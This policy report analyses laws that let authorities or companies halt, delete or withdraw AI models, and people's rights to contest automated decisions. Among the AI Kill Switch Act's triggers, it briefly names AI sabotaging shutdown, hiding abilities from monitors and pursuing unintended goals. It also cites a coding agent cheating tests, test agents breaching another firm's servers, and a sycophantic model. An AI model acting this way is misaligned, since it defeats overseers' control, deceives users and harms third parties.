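Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws because it assigns duties to companies and gives the state a separate power. None of the seven laws specifies how several organisations should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may resume. That matters when an AI agent's model, tools and computing hardware belong to different firms.

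"Seven out of forty" slightly understates how much stop authority the law provides. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would raise the share from 17.5% to 25%. Several others are voluntary standards or company policies, which could hardly bind anyone. Perez also leaves out laws on particular activities, some of which confer stop authority. Texas, for instance, can suspend the authorisation of a self-driving vehicle that is unsafe to operate. The narrower finding that general AI laws rarely let anybody halt a running system is the best supported.

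Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit in their own policies to delay or withhold development or release under certain conditions, but none of these policies provides for halting a model already in use. Companies do sometimes intervene voluntarily. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back part of a model's training in February and frozen some training environments in April. It had not announced either step at the time, so nobody outside the company could have argued that it should do more or less.

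### Stopping provisions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has the most detailed rules, and they work at two levels. The first covers high-risk systems, including AI used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, so it would apply to the housing agency's system.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its name, must build this in. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used according to its instructions, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

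Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, had postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The second level concerns the market. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has let the European Commission require a provider to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The article's wording is "may request", but the request is binding because a provider that ignores it risks the same fine as one that refuses access for an evaluation.

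Perez correctly objects that no public authority may press the stop button described in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. National authorities can still have a running system disabled through a recall, since the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use. But this may be too slow for a system such as an agent that makes payments. An authority that finds a system in breach first gives the operator up to fifteen working days to act, and acts itself only if the operator doesn't.

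A second objection is that companies largely decide when suspension is triggered. The deployer decides whether it has reason to suspect a risk, usually without being able to inspect the model, and judges this against the provider's instructions. A claimant who thinks the whole system is faulty may complain to the national authority, but the authority is only required to take the complaint into account.

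The duty to act can also fall on an organisation that does not run the model. If the housing agency put its own name on a benefits tool it had bought, it would take over the provider's duties for that system, though the supplier might still run the model. The supplier would have to give the agency information and reasonable technical access, but the Act requires these for proving compliance with its rules, not for stopping the system in an emergency.

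### Korea's emergency shutdown

Korea's provision, Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, dates from 2020 and looks much more direct. It lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Only two triggers in the survey, this one and a transitional rule in Vietnam, are based on a risk and do not depend on the regulated company's own judgement.

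But the minister responsible can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, so an agency could order a company to activate one it never installed. Perez's main criticism is that the power is given to every central agency rather than to one in particular, with no staff or procedure for using it. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, mentions the shutdown only to fund research into how it might work.

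### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no such power over AI, which is why the government used export controls in June. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices.
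- It offers that system to others, for example through an API.
- It earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. A covered company would have to keep the ability to stop the model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. There are four kinds of covered incident:

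- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

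The last of these is very broad, since it requires no harm. A programming agent that cheated on a customer's tests might arguably qualify.

Under the bill, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a proportionate response after deciding that an incident had occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The department must consider a graduated scheme that starts with slowing the system or restricting one ability, then moves to suspension, shutdown or a switch to a backup or earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Anadolu Agency notes that the government would have no shutdown switch of its own and no direct access to the company's servers. The company would carry out the order, preserve the weights and operating records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this by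 audit or inspection.

Penalties reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so defying the rules would ruin it.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This process would be faster and clearer than the one Anthropic had in June. But Perez points out that the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming service, so a company that fixed the fault could still have no defined way to get the order lifted.

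Only the company could use these procedures. The bill would entitle users, where practicable, to notice of how the order might affect them, but not to an appeal. A hospital that relied on the model could lose it overnight and would have to depend on the developer to raise its case. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* describes this as another continuity risk for businesses that build critical work around hosted models. Under Perez's own, more generous proposal, each order would state its reasons, expire unless renewed, and be open to prompt review by the parties it affects.

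### Would the bill have reached the events behind it?

An incident is covered only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) This exclusion makes sense because developers run tests to try to provoke sabotage or concealment, and they would run fewer if every success could bring a federal order.

The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began in such a test. Anadolu Agency concludes that the attack would not necessarily have triggered the bill's emergency powers, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists this as an open question. The bill's text supports either answer. It defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and agents that had reached another company's servers were no longer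 in one. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running. Congress could cover such cases by ending the exclusion once a test affects anyone outside it.

The June directive probably falls outside the bill too. Tricking a model into revealing vulnerabilities is misuse, but the model did not resist shutdown, hide anything or adopt a goal of its own, and nobody died or lost $100 million. The Homeland Security Secretary would therefore have had no covered incident on which to base an order.

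### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue mainly that no law ensures that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or escapes control, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call. Lieu adds that the government needs a clear process as well as the authority. Moran presents the bill as compatible with continued progress in AI, so long as people can still control the technology.

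Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He doubts that officials could act quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face case supports him, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and until then no order could have named the right company. His objection is weaker against the other half of the bill, which requires companies to maintain working controls, because they can use those controls without waiting for a government order.

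Thierer's second worry is that a government able to switch off an information service could use that power against speech it dislikes. Congress abandoned a similar proposal for the internet in 2010 partly for this reason. The June directive shows that the worry is reasonable, but also that officials can already stop a model without this bill, through an unpublished order with no stated legal basis. A statute with defined triggers and court review would be an improvement if officials had to use it, but the bill would not stop them from using export controls again.

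He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as a target and stop competing on safety, which is a real risk with any standard. He warns that American developers would carry a burden that Chinese ones do not. That is hard to assess, but the bill applies only to companies with very large revenues, and most of them presumably already keep the ability to switch off their own products.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) find that lawmakers' proposals leave it dangerously unclear who could order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. This bill fairly clearly gives the decision to the Homeland Security Secretary, but when a shutdown would be justified depends heavily on how officials would interpret "loss of control".

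### Congress and California in late 2026

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before Congress ended on 3 January 2027, because otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, which improved his position.

The main rival is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill on the oversight of advanced models from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu rejects federal rules that cap what states may require. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws survive, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Lieu was also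 drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

The Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote, but that it was still unclear what any legislation would look like. They think states may move faster than Congress.

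In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative under their control, and to consider the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but he changed direction in September 2026 with an executive order. Chen (2026) reports in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* that the order calls for an expert panel to develop new AI safety measures. The panel's recommendations would need legal force before anyone could rely on them to stop a model. Perez, writing two weeks later, found no American law or order specific to AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

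### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further, using ordinary consumer law to require companies to destroy models as well as data.

In May 2021, the FTC ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The company also had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the facial data it had extracted without consent. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and had kept photos from closed accounts despite promising to delete them. The reasoning is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use.

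The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the system had produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers, and that false matches were more likely in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms derived from them, and to tell outside companies that held them to do the same. If Rite Aid later used a similar system, it would have to notify people and investigate their complaints, neither of which had been guaranteed before.

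Checking that a model is gone is much harder than checking that a service has stopped. Anyone can send a request to a service and see whether it responds, but a model is a set of files, and copies may survive in backups, on an engineer's laptop or with a customer. The FTC required Everalbum to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Lying in it would be a crime, which gives the company a strong reason to be honest, but the FTC still depends on the company to know where all its copies are.

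Technical checks can only partly confirm that a company has deleted a model. An inspector who has the original file's fingerprint, calculated as for a tamper-evident log, can search the company's computers for exact copies, but a little further training changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. The company might also have used the model it was ordered to delete to train a new one, with none of the old files. An inspector could test whether a suspicious model recognises the original users' faces unusually well, but the order requires the company to delete many of the photos this test would need, so users would have to supply their own.

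A mistaken deletion also cannot be undone. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require a company to preserve the weights of a stopped model, which would let investigators find the cause of the problem and let the company resume using the model if it wins its appeal. But if the company should never have had the model, as with Everalbum, letting it keep the weights would defeat the purpose of the order. A regulator could address both concerns by having an independent custodian hold a sealed copy until the time for appeals has passed.

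Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the limits of the FTC's authority. The people in the photographs could not sue under the law that the FTC enforces. They could only complain to the agency and hope it would act.

### When a company withdraws or alters its own model

Companies decide most changes to AI systems themselves, without an order from a public authority, and users find out afterwards. In early February 2023, Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, removed the erotic role-play it had offered paying users. Many users said their companion had become cold or seemed like a different person, and moderators of a user forum posted suicide-prevention resources. At about the same time, Italy's data-protection authority, whose complaint was nearly the opposite of the users', ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile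 people.

Luka partly reversed the change in March 2023, letting people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version while newer users got only the altered one. It did so because of publicity and the threat of lost subscriptions, and no tribunal had reviewed the change.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it to paying subscribers within days after strong protests from users who preferred the older model's warmth. Chief executive Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is still several hundred thousand people in a service with hundreds of millions of users. Users organised petitions and cancelled subscriptions, but OpenAI went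 ahead with the removal.

The remedies available to these users were mostly ways of leaving:

| Remedy | What it could achieve | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Public protest | A reversal, if the company feared losing enough customers | Any reversal the company did not want |
| Cancelling | An end to future payments | Access to the old model |
| EU consumer law | In some cases, termination free of charge and a refund for the unused period | A right to keep the old version |
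| A data-protection request | A copy of the user's conversations | The weights that produced the replies |
| The developers' API | Continued use of GPT-4o for a time, for those able to set it up | The same product, or a lasting guarantee |

The EU's 2019 directive on digital content is the strongest of these. If a change makes a service noticeably worse for a consumer, they can generally end the contract within 30 days without charge, unless the company lets them keep the unmodified version. The contract must also allow such a change and give a valid reason for it. Ending the contract helps someone who wants their money back, but it doesn't restore the earlier version of a chatbot that someone has talked to every day for two years.

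Perez's survey includes one rule closer to what they wanted. China's 2026 measures on human-like AI require providers to notify users before a service ends and to set security requirements for its termination in advance, but users still have no say in whether the service ends.

Giving users a right to keep an old model would go too far. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, and several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that the model contributed to a relative's suicide. A developer has to be able to withdraw a model that harms people, including people who are attached to it. Publishing the weights would let users run the model themselves, but the developer could then never withdraw it.

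More modest duties would place little burden on companies. A company could give several months' notice before withdrawing a model, unless safety requires faster action, state its reason, and let users export their conversations in a format other services can read. It could also be required to answer objections from people who would suffer more than inconvenience, such as a disabled user who has built daily routines around one model. OpenAI's two weeks' notice fell well short of this, and its users had no one to appeal to.

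## What rights does a person have to contest an automated decision?

People often have more remedies when software denies them a loan, a job or a benefit than the few available to users who lose a favourite chatbot. Laws in Europe and parts of the United States entitle them to an explanation, a human review or both. The laws differ in which decisions they cover and who reviews them. Whether they go far enough depends on why people should have these rights.

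### Reasons for a right to challenge

Automated decisions are sometimes wrong, and the affected person may be the only one who knows why, as the housing claimant did. But if the right to contest them served only to correct errors, it would be worth having only while it did so more efficiently than other methods.

Many people think a claimant deserves a hearing even when the refusal would stand. Listening to someone's answer and replying to it treats them as a person who can give and understand reasons. A correct refusal can therefore still seem unfair if the claimant had no chance to respond. This reasoning doesn't justify a hearing that could never change the result, which might well be more insulting than no hearing.

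Due process is the legal principle that a public body should not take something important from a person without notice and a fair chance to respond. It developed as a limit on governments. The argument that companies need no such limit because dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere is weak when most lenders buy their credit scores from the same firm.

Pettit's idea of non-domination, which Rost applied to AI developers, is more demanding. Even if an agency corrected every mistake a claimant pointed out, the claimant would still depend on its goodwill unless somebody outside the agency could make it act. Review by the agency's own staff may therefore correct errors while leaving the agency's power unchecked.

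### Individual challenges or audits

In 2021, the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban observed that US proposals for regulating algorithms had mostly settled on audits and impact assessments and largely ignored calls for individual due process. They found good reasons for a right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. To see how this right might work at scale, they compared four existing systems for handling disputes. The systems differ in how precisely the law specifies the procedure and in whether it also gives people a substantive right.

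American rules for disputed credit-card charges give a customer 60 days to object in writing. The card issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, and may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Private companies can evidently handle many challenges when the rules are this specific, though a wrong charge is easier to define than a wrong hiring decision.

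Audits are useful because they can reveal unequal treatment that one person cannot see. Suppose a model refuses 150 of 1,000 claimants from one district and 100 of 1,000 equally eligible claimants from another. None of the refused claimants can tell from their own letter that the model treats the districts differently, but an auditor with all 2,000 records can. If an audit leads the controller to correct the model, it may also help people who lack the time or confidence to complain.

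However, an audit of the model would probably have missed the error in the housing claimant's case, because the decision to refuse the claim was correct according to the agency's records. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports on a workshop about government AI, adds that challenging one decision can uncover an error that affects many people. An agency needs both methods, because audits are better at finding faults in the model and challenges are better at finding false facts about individuals.

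### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit has legal effects. An automatic refusal of credit usually counts as similarly significant, but an ordinary targeted advertisement usually doesn't.

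There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the data controller.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The housing agency would need the second exception, authorisation by law, because it has no contract with claimants and people who need housing can hardly refuse consent. Under that exception, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to the authorising law, but the EU's Court of Justice stated in 2023 that they must include at least the same three rights.

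The GDPR sets few rules for how a challenge should work. It does not specify what evidence the reviewer must consider, or whether the decision is suspended during the review. The general rule for requests gives the organisation one month to respond, which it can extend by two more months.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A decision is therefore still covered if a caseworker approves whatever appears on the screen, but not if the caseworker properly considers each claim. This can leave the claimant worse off, because even a conscientious caseworker may miss many errors, and their review would remove the claimant's right under the GDPR to contest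 the decision.

### The Uber and Ola cases

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's claim that humans had been involved in its decisions to close several drivers' accounts. Uber had closed the accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. It said a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal judges found that the human involvement Uber had demonstrated was little more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. The judgment is important because it put the burden of proof on the company. Only Uber knew what its reviewers did, so a driver could not have proved that nobody had seriously considered the case.

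On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company. It treated Ola's fraud-probability scores and its profiles of drivers' earnings as automated decision-making because they affected the work drivers received. A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even if it doesn't dismiss anyone.

The drivers won information about how the companies had made these decisions. This information is useful for preparing a challenge but does not by itself restore a driver's account.

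### Scores from another company: SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Deciding whether a human was involved is harder when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a German lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for details. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

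On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument that only the lender made a decision, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it.

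The Court did not define "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case said a low score almost always led to refusal. If a bank refused 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, the ruling would clearly apply. If it refused 60, lawyers could argue either way. An applicant would need the bank's figures to know which of these situations they were in.

The ruling would not necessarily make an AI developer responsible for every decision based on its model. SCHUFA collected data about people and scored them for its own business. A developer that only runs the housing agency's requests, on the agency's instructions, is probably not a data controller for those decisions, so the claimant would have to challenge the agency.

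The next case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), was about what such a company must explain. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. She relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court tied this duty to Article 22, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision they don't understand. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court,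 which then weighs both sides' interests.

### Explanation without appeal in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 can apply even when a caseworker made the final decision and their involvement ruled out Article 22 of the GDPR.

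But Article 86 doesn't require the deployer to reconsider its decision. The housing agency could meet its duty by telling the claimant that its model had found an income above the limit, and leave the refusal in place. An appeal needs someone who will look at the bank statement and can reverse the decision. A complaint to the national authority under Article 85 doesn't guarantee that, because the authority doesn't have to decide the individual case.

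Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, objects that explanations of complex models usually come from separate methods that only approximate the model's reasoning, so they may be wrong or inspire false confidence. Douglas concludes that organisations should use only interpretable models for fully automated decisions. The objection is sound, but most disputes don't require so strict a rule. The housing claimant, for example, needs only the recorded income and the limit.

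Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, because people cannot ask for an explanation of a system they don't know about. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that the May 2026 deal on the omnibus, which delayed the Act's high-risk rules, set fixed application dates for this duty. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the delayed rules about which systems count as high-risk, so a benefit claimant probably cannot rely on it before those rules start on 2 December 2027.

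### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps a much fuller procedure, whether they are employees or self-employed. It covers cleaning, care work and translation as well as driving and deliveries. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. Workers can get an explanation of any decision an automated system took or supported, and can ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

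The words "or supported" extend these duties beyond the "solely" automated decisions covered by Article 22, so Uber could not avoid them by proving that its reviewers took their work seriously.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that the Commission urged governments at the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which can fine them.

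This does not immediately help a German courier whose account an algorithm has blocked, because a directive generally creates no duties for private companies until national law implements it. The courier would still have to rely on existing law, including Article 22.

### A looser Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a second omnibus, on data protection. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments in the Council of the EU seem to have shared this concern. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

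The second compromise also kept the prohibition but clarified when a decision counts as necessary for a contract. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it instead. Data-protection authorities have read "necessary" strictly, so a lender with enough loan officers would struggle to show that it needs to automate every refusal. The new reading would make this much easier. Applicants would keep their right to contest a refusal afterwards, but fewer of them would have a person decide their case initially.

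The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the main changes to the GDPR and does not mention Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can begin only once its members agree their own position. Article 22 stays as it is until the Council and Parliament reach a deal.

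The United Kingdom has already gone further in loosening its rules on automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 received royal assent on 19 June 2025. The Act replaces the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most decisions with significant effects without meeting one of the three old exceptions. The old restrictions still apply, mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

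In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result. The British law defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and lets the government issue regulations on what that means. People who object to having a machine decide at all have lost a good deal of protection, though little has changed for those who mainly want an error corrected.

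### California and Colorado

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the rules that two American states will introduce on 1 January 2027. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, and only when technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

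Colorado's law, SB 26-189, has no size threshold and applies if the technology "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Suppose a loan officer properly weighs a computer-generated score along with an applicant's payslips, and refuses the loan because the score is low. The applicant would have rights under Colorado's law but not under California's rules.

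In California, a covered business must offer people either an opt-out from the automated process or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, and the business chooses which. An opt-out helps people who distrust the technology from the start, but an appeal is more useful to those who learn of an error when they are refused. A business need not offer either for some tools, including those that only assess whether an applicant can do a job, provided they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

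In Colorado, the deployer must describe the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days of an adverse outcome, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. The consumer can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). People can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, an applicant can correct a record that counts a repayment as income, but must dispute a risk score they think is too high through human review.

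Colorado's law covers decisions about public benefits and insurance, which California's rules leave out. But it does not protect independent contractors or, in employment cases, people who live outside the state, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations On Employers*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a consumer who receives a careless review cannot sue under it.

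Colorado has already moved its start date more than once. The legislature postponed a broader 2024 law, then replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law too. The detailed rules were still an interim draft at a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's department offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date for both states.

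### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution gives people a much older right against public bodies. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fifth binds the federal government in the same way. Both apply whether a person or a program made the decision, but they generally don't bind private companies.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it set out three factors for deciding how much procedure someone is owed:

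- the importance of what they stand to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose one refusal in ten is wrong and a hearing corrects half of these errors. A hundred hearings at 200 each would cost 20,000 and correct five refusals, or 4,000 per correction. If a wrongly refused claimant would lose 6,000 (500 a month for a year), the hearings are worth holding. Judges do not literally do this calculation, and they would also consider that a family might lose its home.

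The protection is less certain for someone applying for a benefit for the first time. The Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants, and not only current recipients, have a property interest in the benefit, although most federal appeals courts that have considered the question think they do.

Due process also requires notice that people can understand and act on. The workshop that Lawfare describes recommended that agencies never let a program's criteria replace those in the law. If the legal test for a disability benefit is medical necessity, an applicant should be able to use facts the program left out to show that they meet it. This safeguard matters because a reviewer who merely reruns the program's checklist will repeat any mistake in it.

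### Who does the reviewing?

| Law | Whom it protects | What triggers the right | Who must review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People whose data an organisation processes under EU law | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Someone acting for the data controller | In force; amendments under negotiation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People subject to decisions based on most listed high-risk systems | Legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful | Nobody; the deployer only explains | Probably not usable before 2 December 2027 |
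| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | A decision that an automated system took or supported | The platform | Due in national law on 2 December 2026; most countries late |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | People whose data an organisation processes under UK law | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Someone acting for the data controller | In force since February 2026 |
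| California's rules | Californians dealing with larger businesses | A significant decision in which technology substantially replaces a human | A human with authority to overturn it, unless the business offers an opt-out | Start on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Colorado consumers, but not independent contractors | An adverse outcome that technology materially influenced | A trained person with authority to override it | Starts on 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
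| US due process | People facing a loss of liberty or property at the hands of government | The loss itself, automated or not | An impartial decision-maker | Long established |

Of the laws in the table that provide for review, only American due process expressly requires an impartial reviewer. The reviewer can work for the same agency but, under *Goldberg*, cannot have taken part in the original decision. The other laws let an organisation review its own decisions. Self-review may be enough to catch a misread payslip, but it is less convincing when the organisation would have to admit a fault that affects thousands of other people.

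Under the GDPR, a person can complain to the data-protection authority, go to court and claim compensation. The authority and the courts mainly decide whether the organisation handled the data lawfully, and will not usually decide whether, for example, someone qualifies for housing benefit.

Older laws that don't mention AI may offer a better remedy than newer laws that do. If a British council refuses someone housing benefit, that person can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the council and can replace its decision. The claimant doesn't first have to prove that a computer was involved.

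## What must a controller disclose for a challenge to succeed?

A tribunal can replace a wrong decision only after someone shows that it is wrong. In the housing case, the claimant has a bank statement and the agency has nearly all the other evidence, so the claimant's chances depend heavily on what the agency kept and is willing to hand over.

### Five ways a challenge can fail

Matthew Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* distinguishes five points at which a challenge can break down. For the refused claimant, they would look like this:

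- Opacity: the agency gives no reason for the refusal.
- Explanation without evidence: the agency tells the claimant that their income is too high, but not what figure it used, so they cannot check it.
- Evidence without a forum: the claimant sees the 1,700 and knows it is wrong, but has nobody to appeal to.
- A forum without standards: an appeals panel exists, but no rule defines income, so the panel can decide however it likes.
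- Standards without remedies: the panel agrees that a repayment is not income, but the agency never corrects the record.

Laws that require an explanation mostly deal with opacity. An agency can obey them fully and still leave the claimant stuck at any of the other four points. Stewart concentrates on explanation without evidence but does not claim that it is the most common failure.

### Evidence and success in litigated cases

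Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory disputes from 2012 to 2025 over algorithmic decisions in areas such as hiring, credit, benefits and criminal justice. Access to evidence counted as full if the challengers obtained the system's inputs, its outputs and either its logic or comparable cases, and as partial if they had only outputs or could infer a pattern from aggregate data. Success meant a favourable judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

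| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
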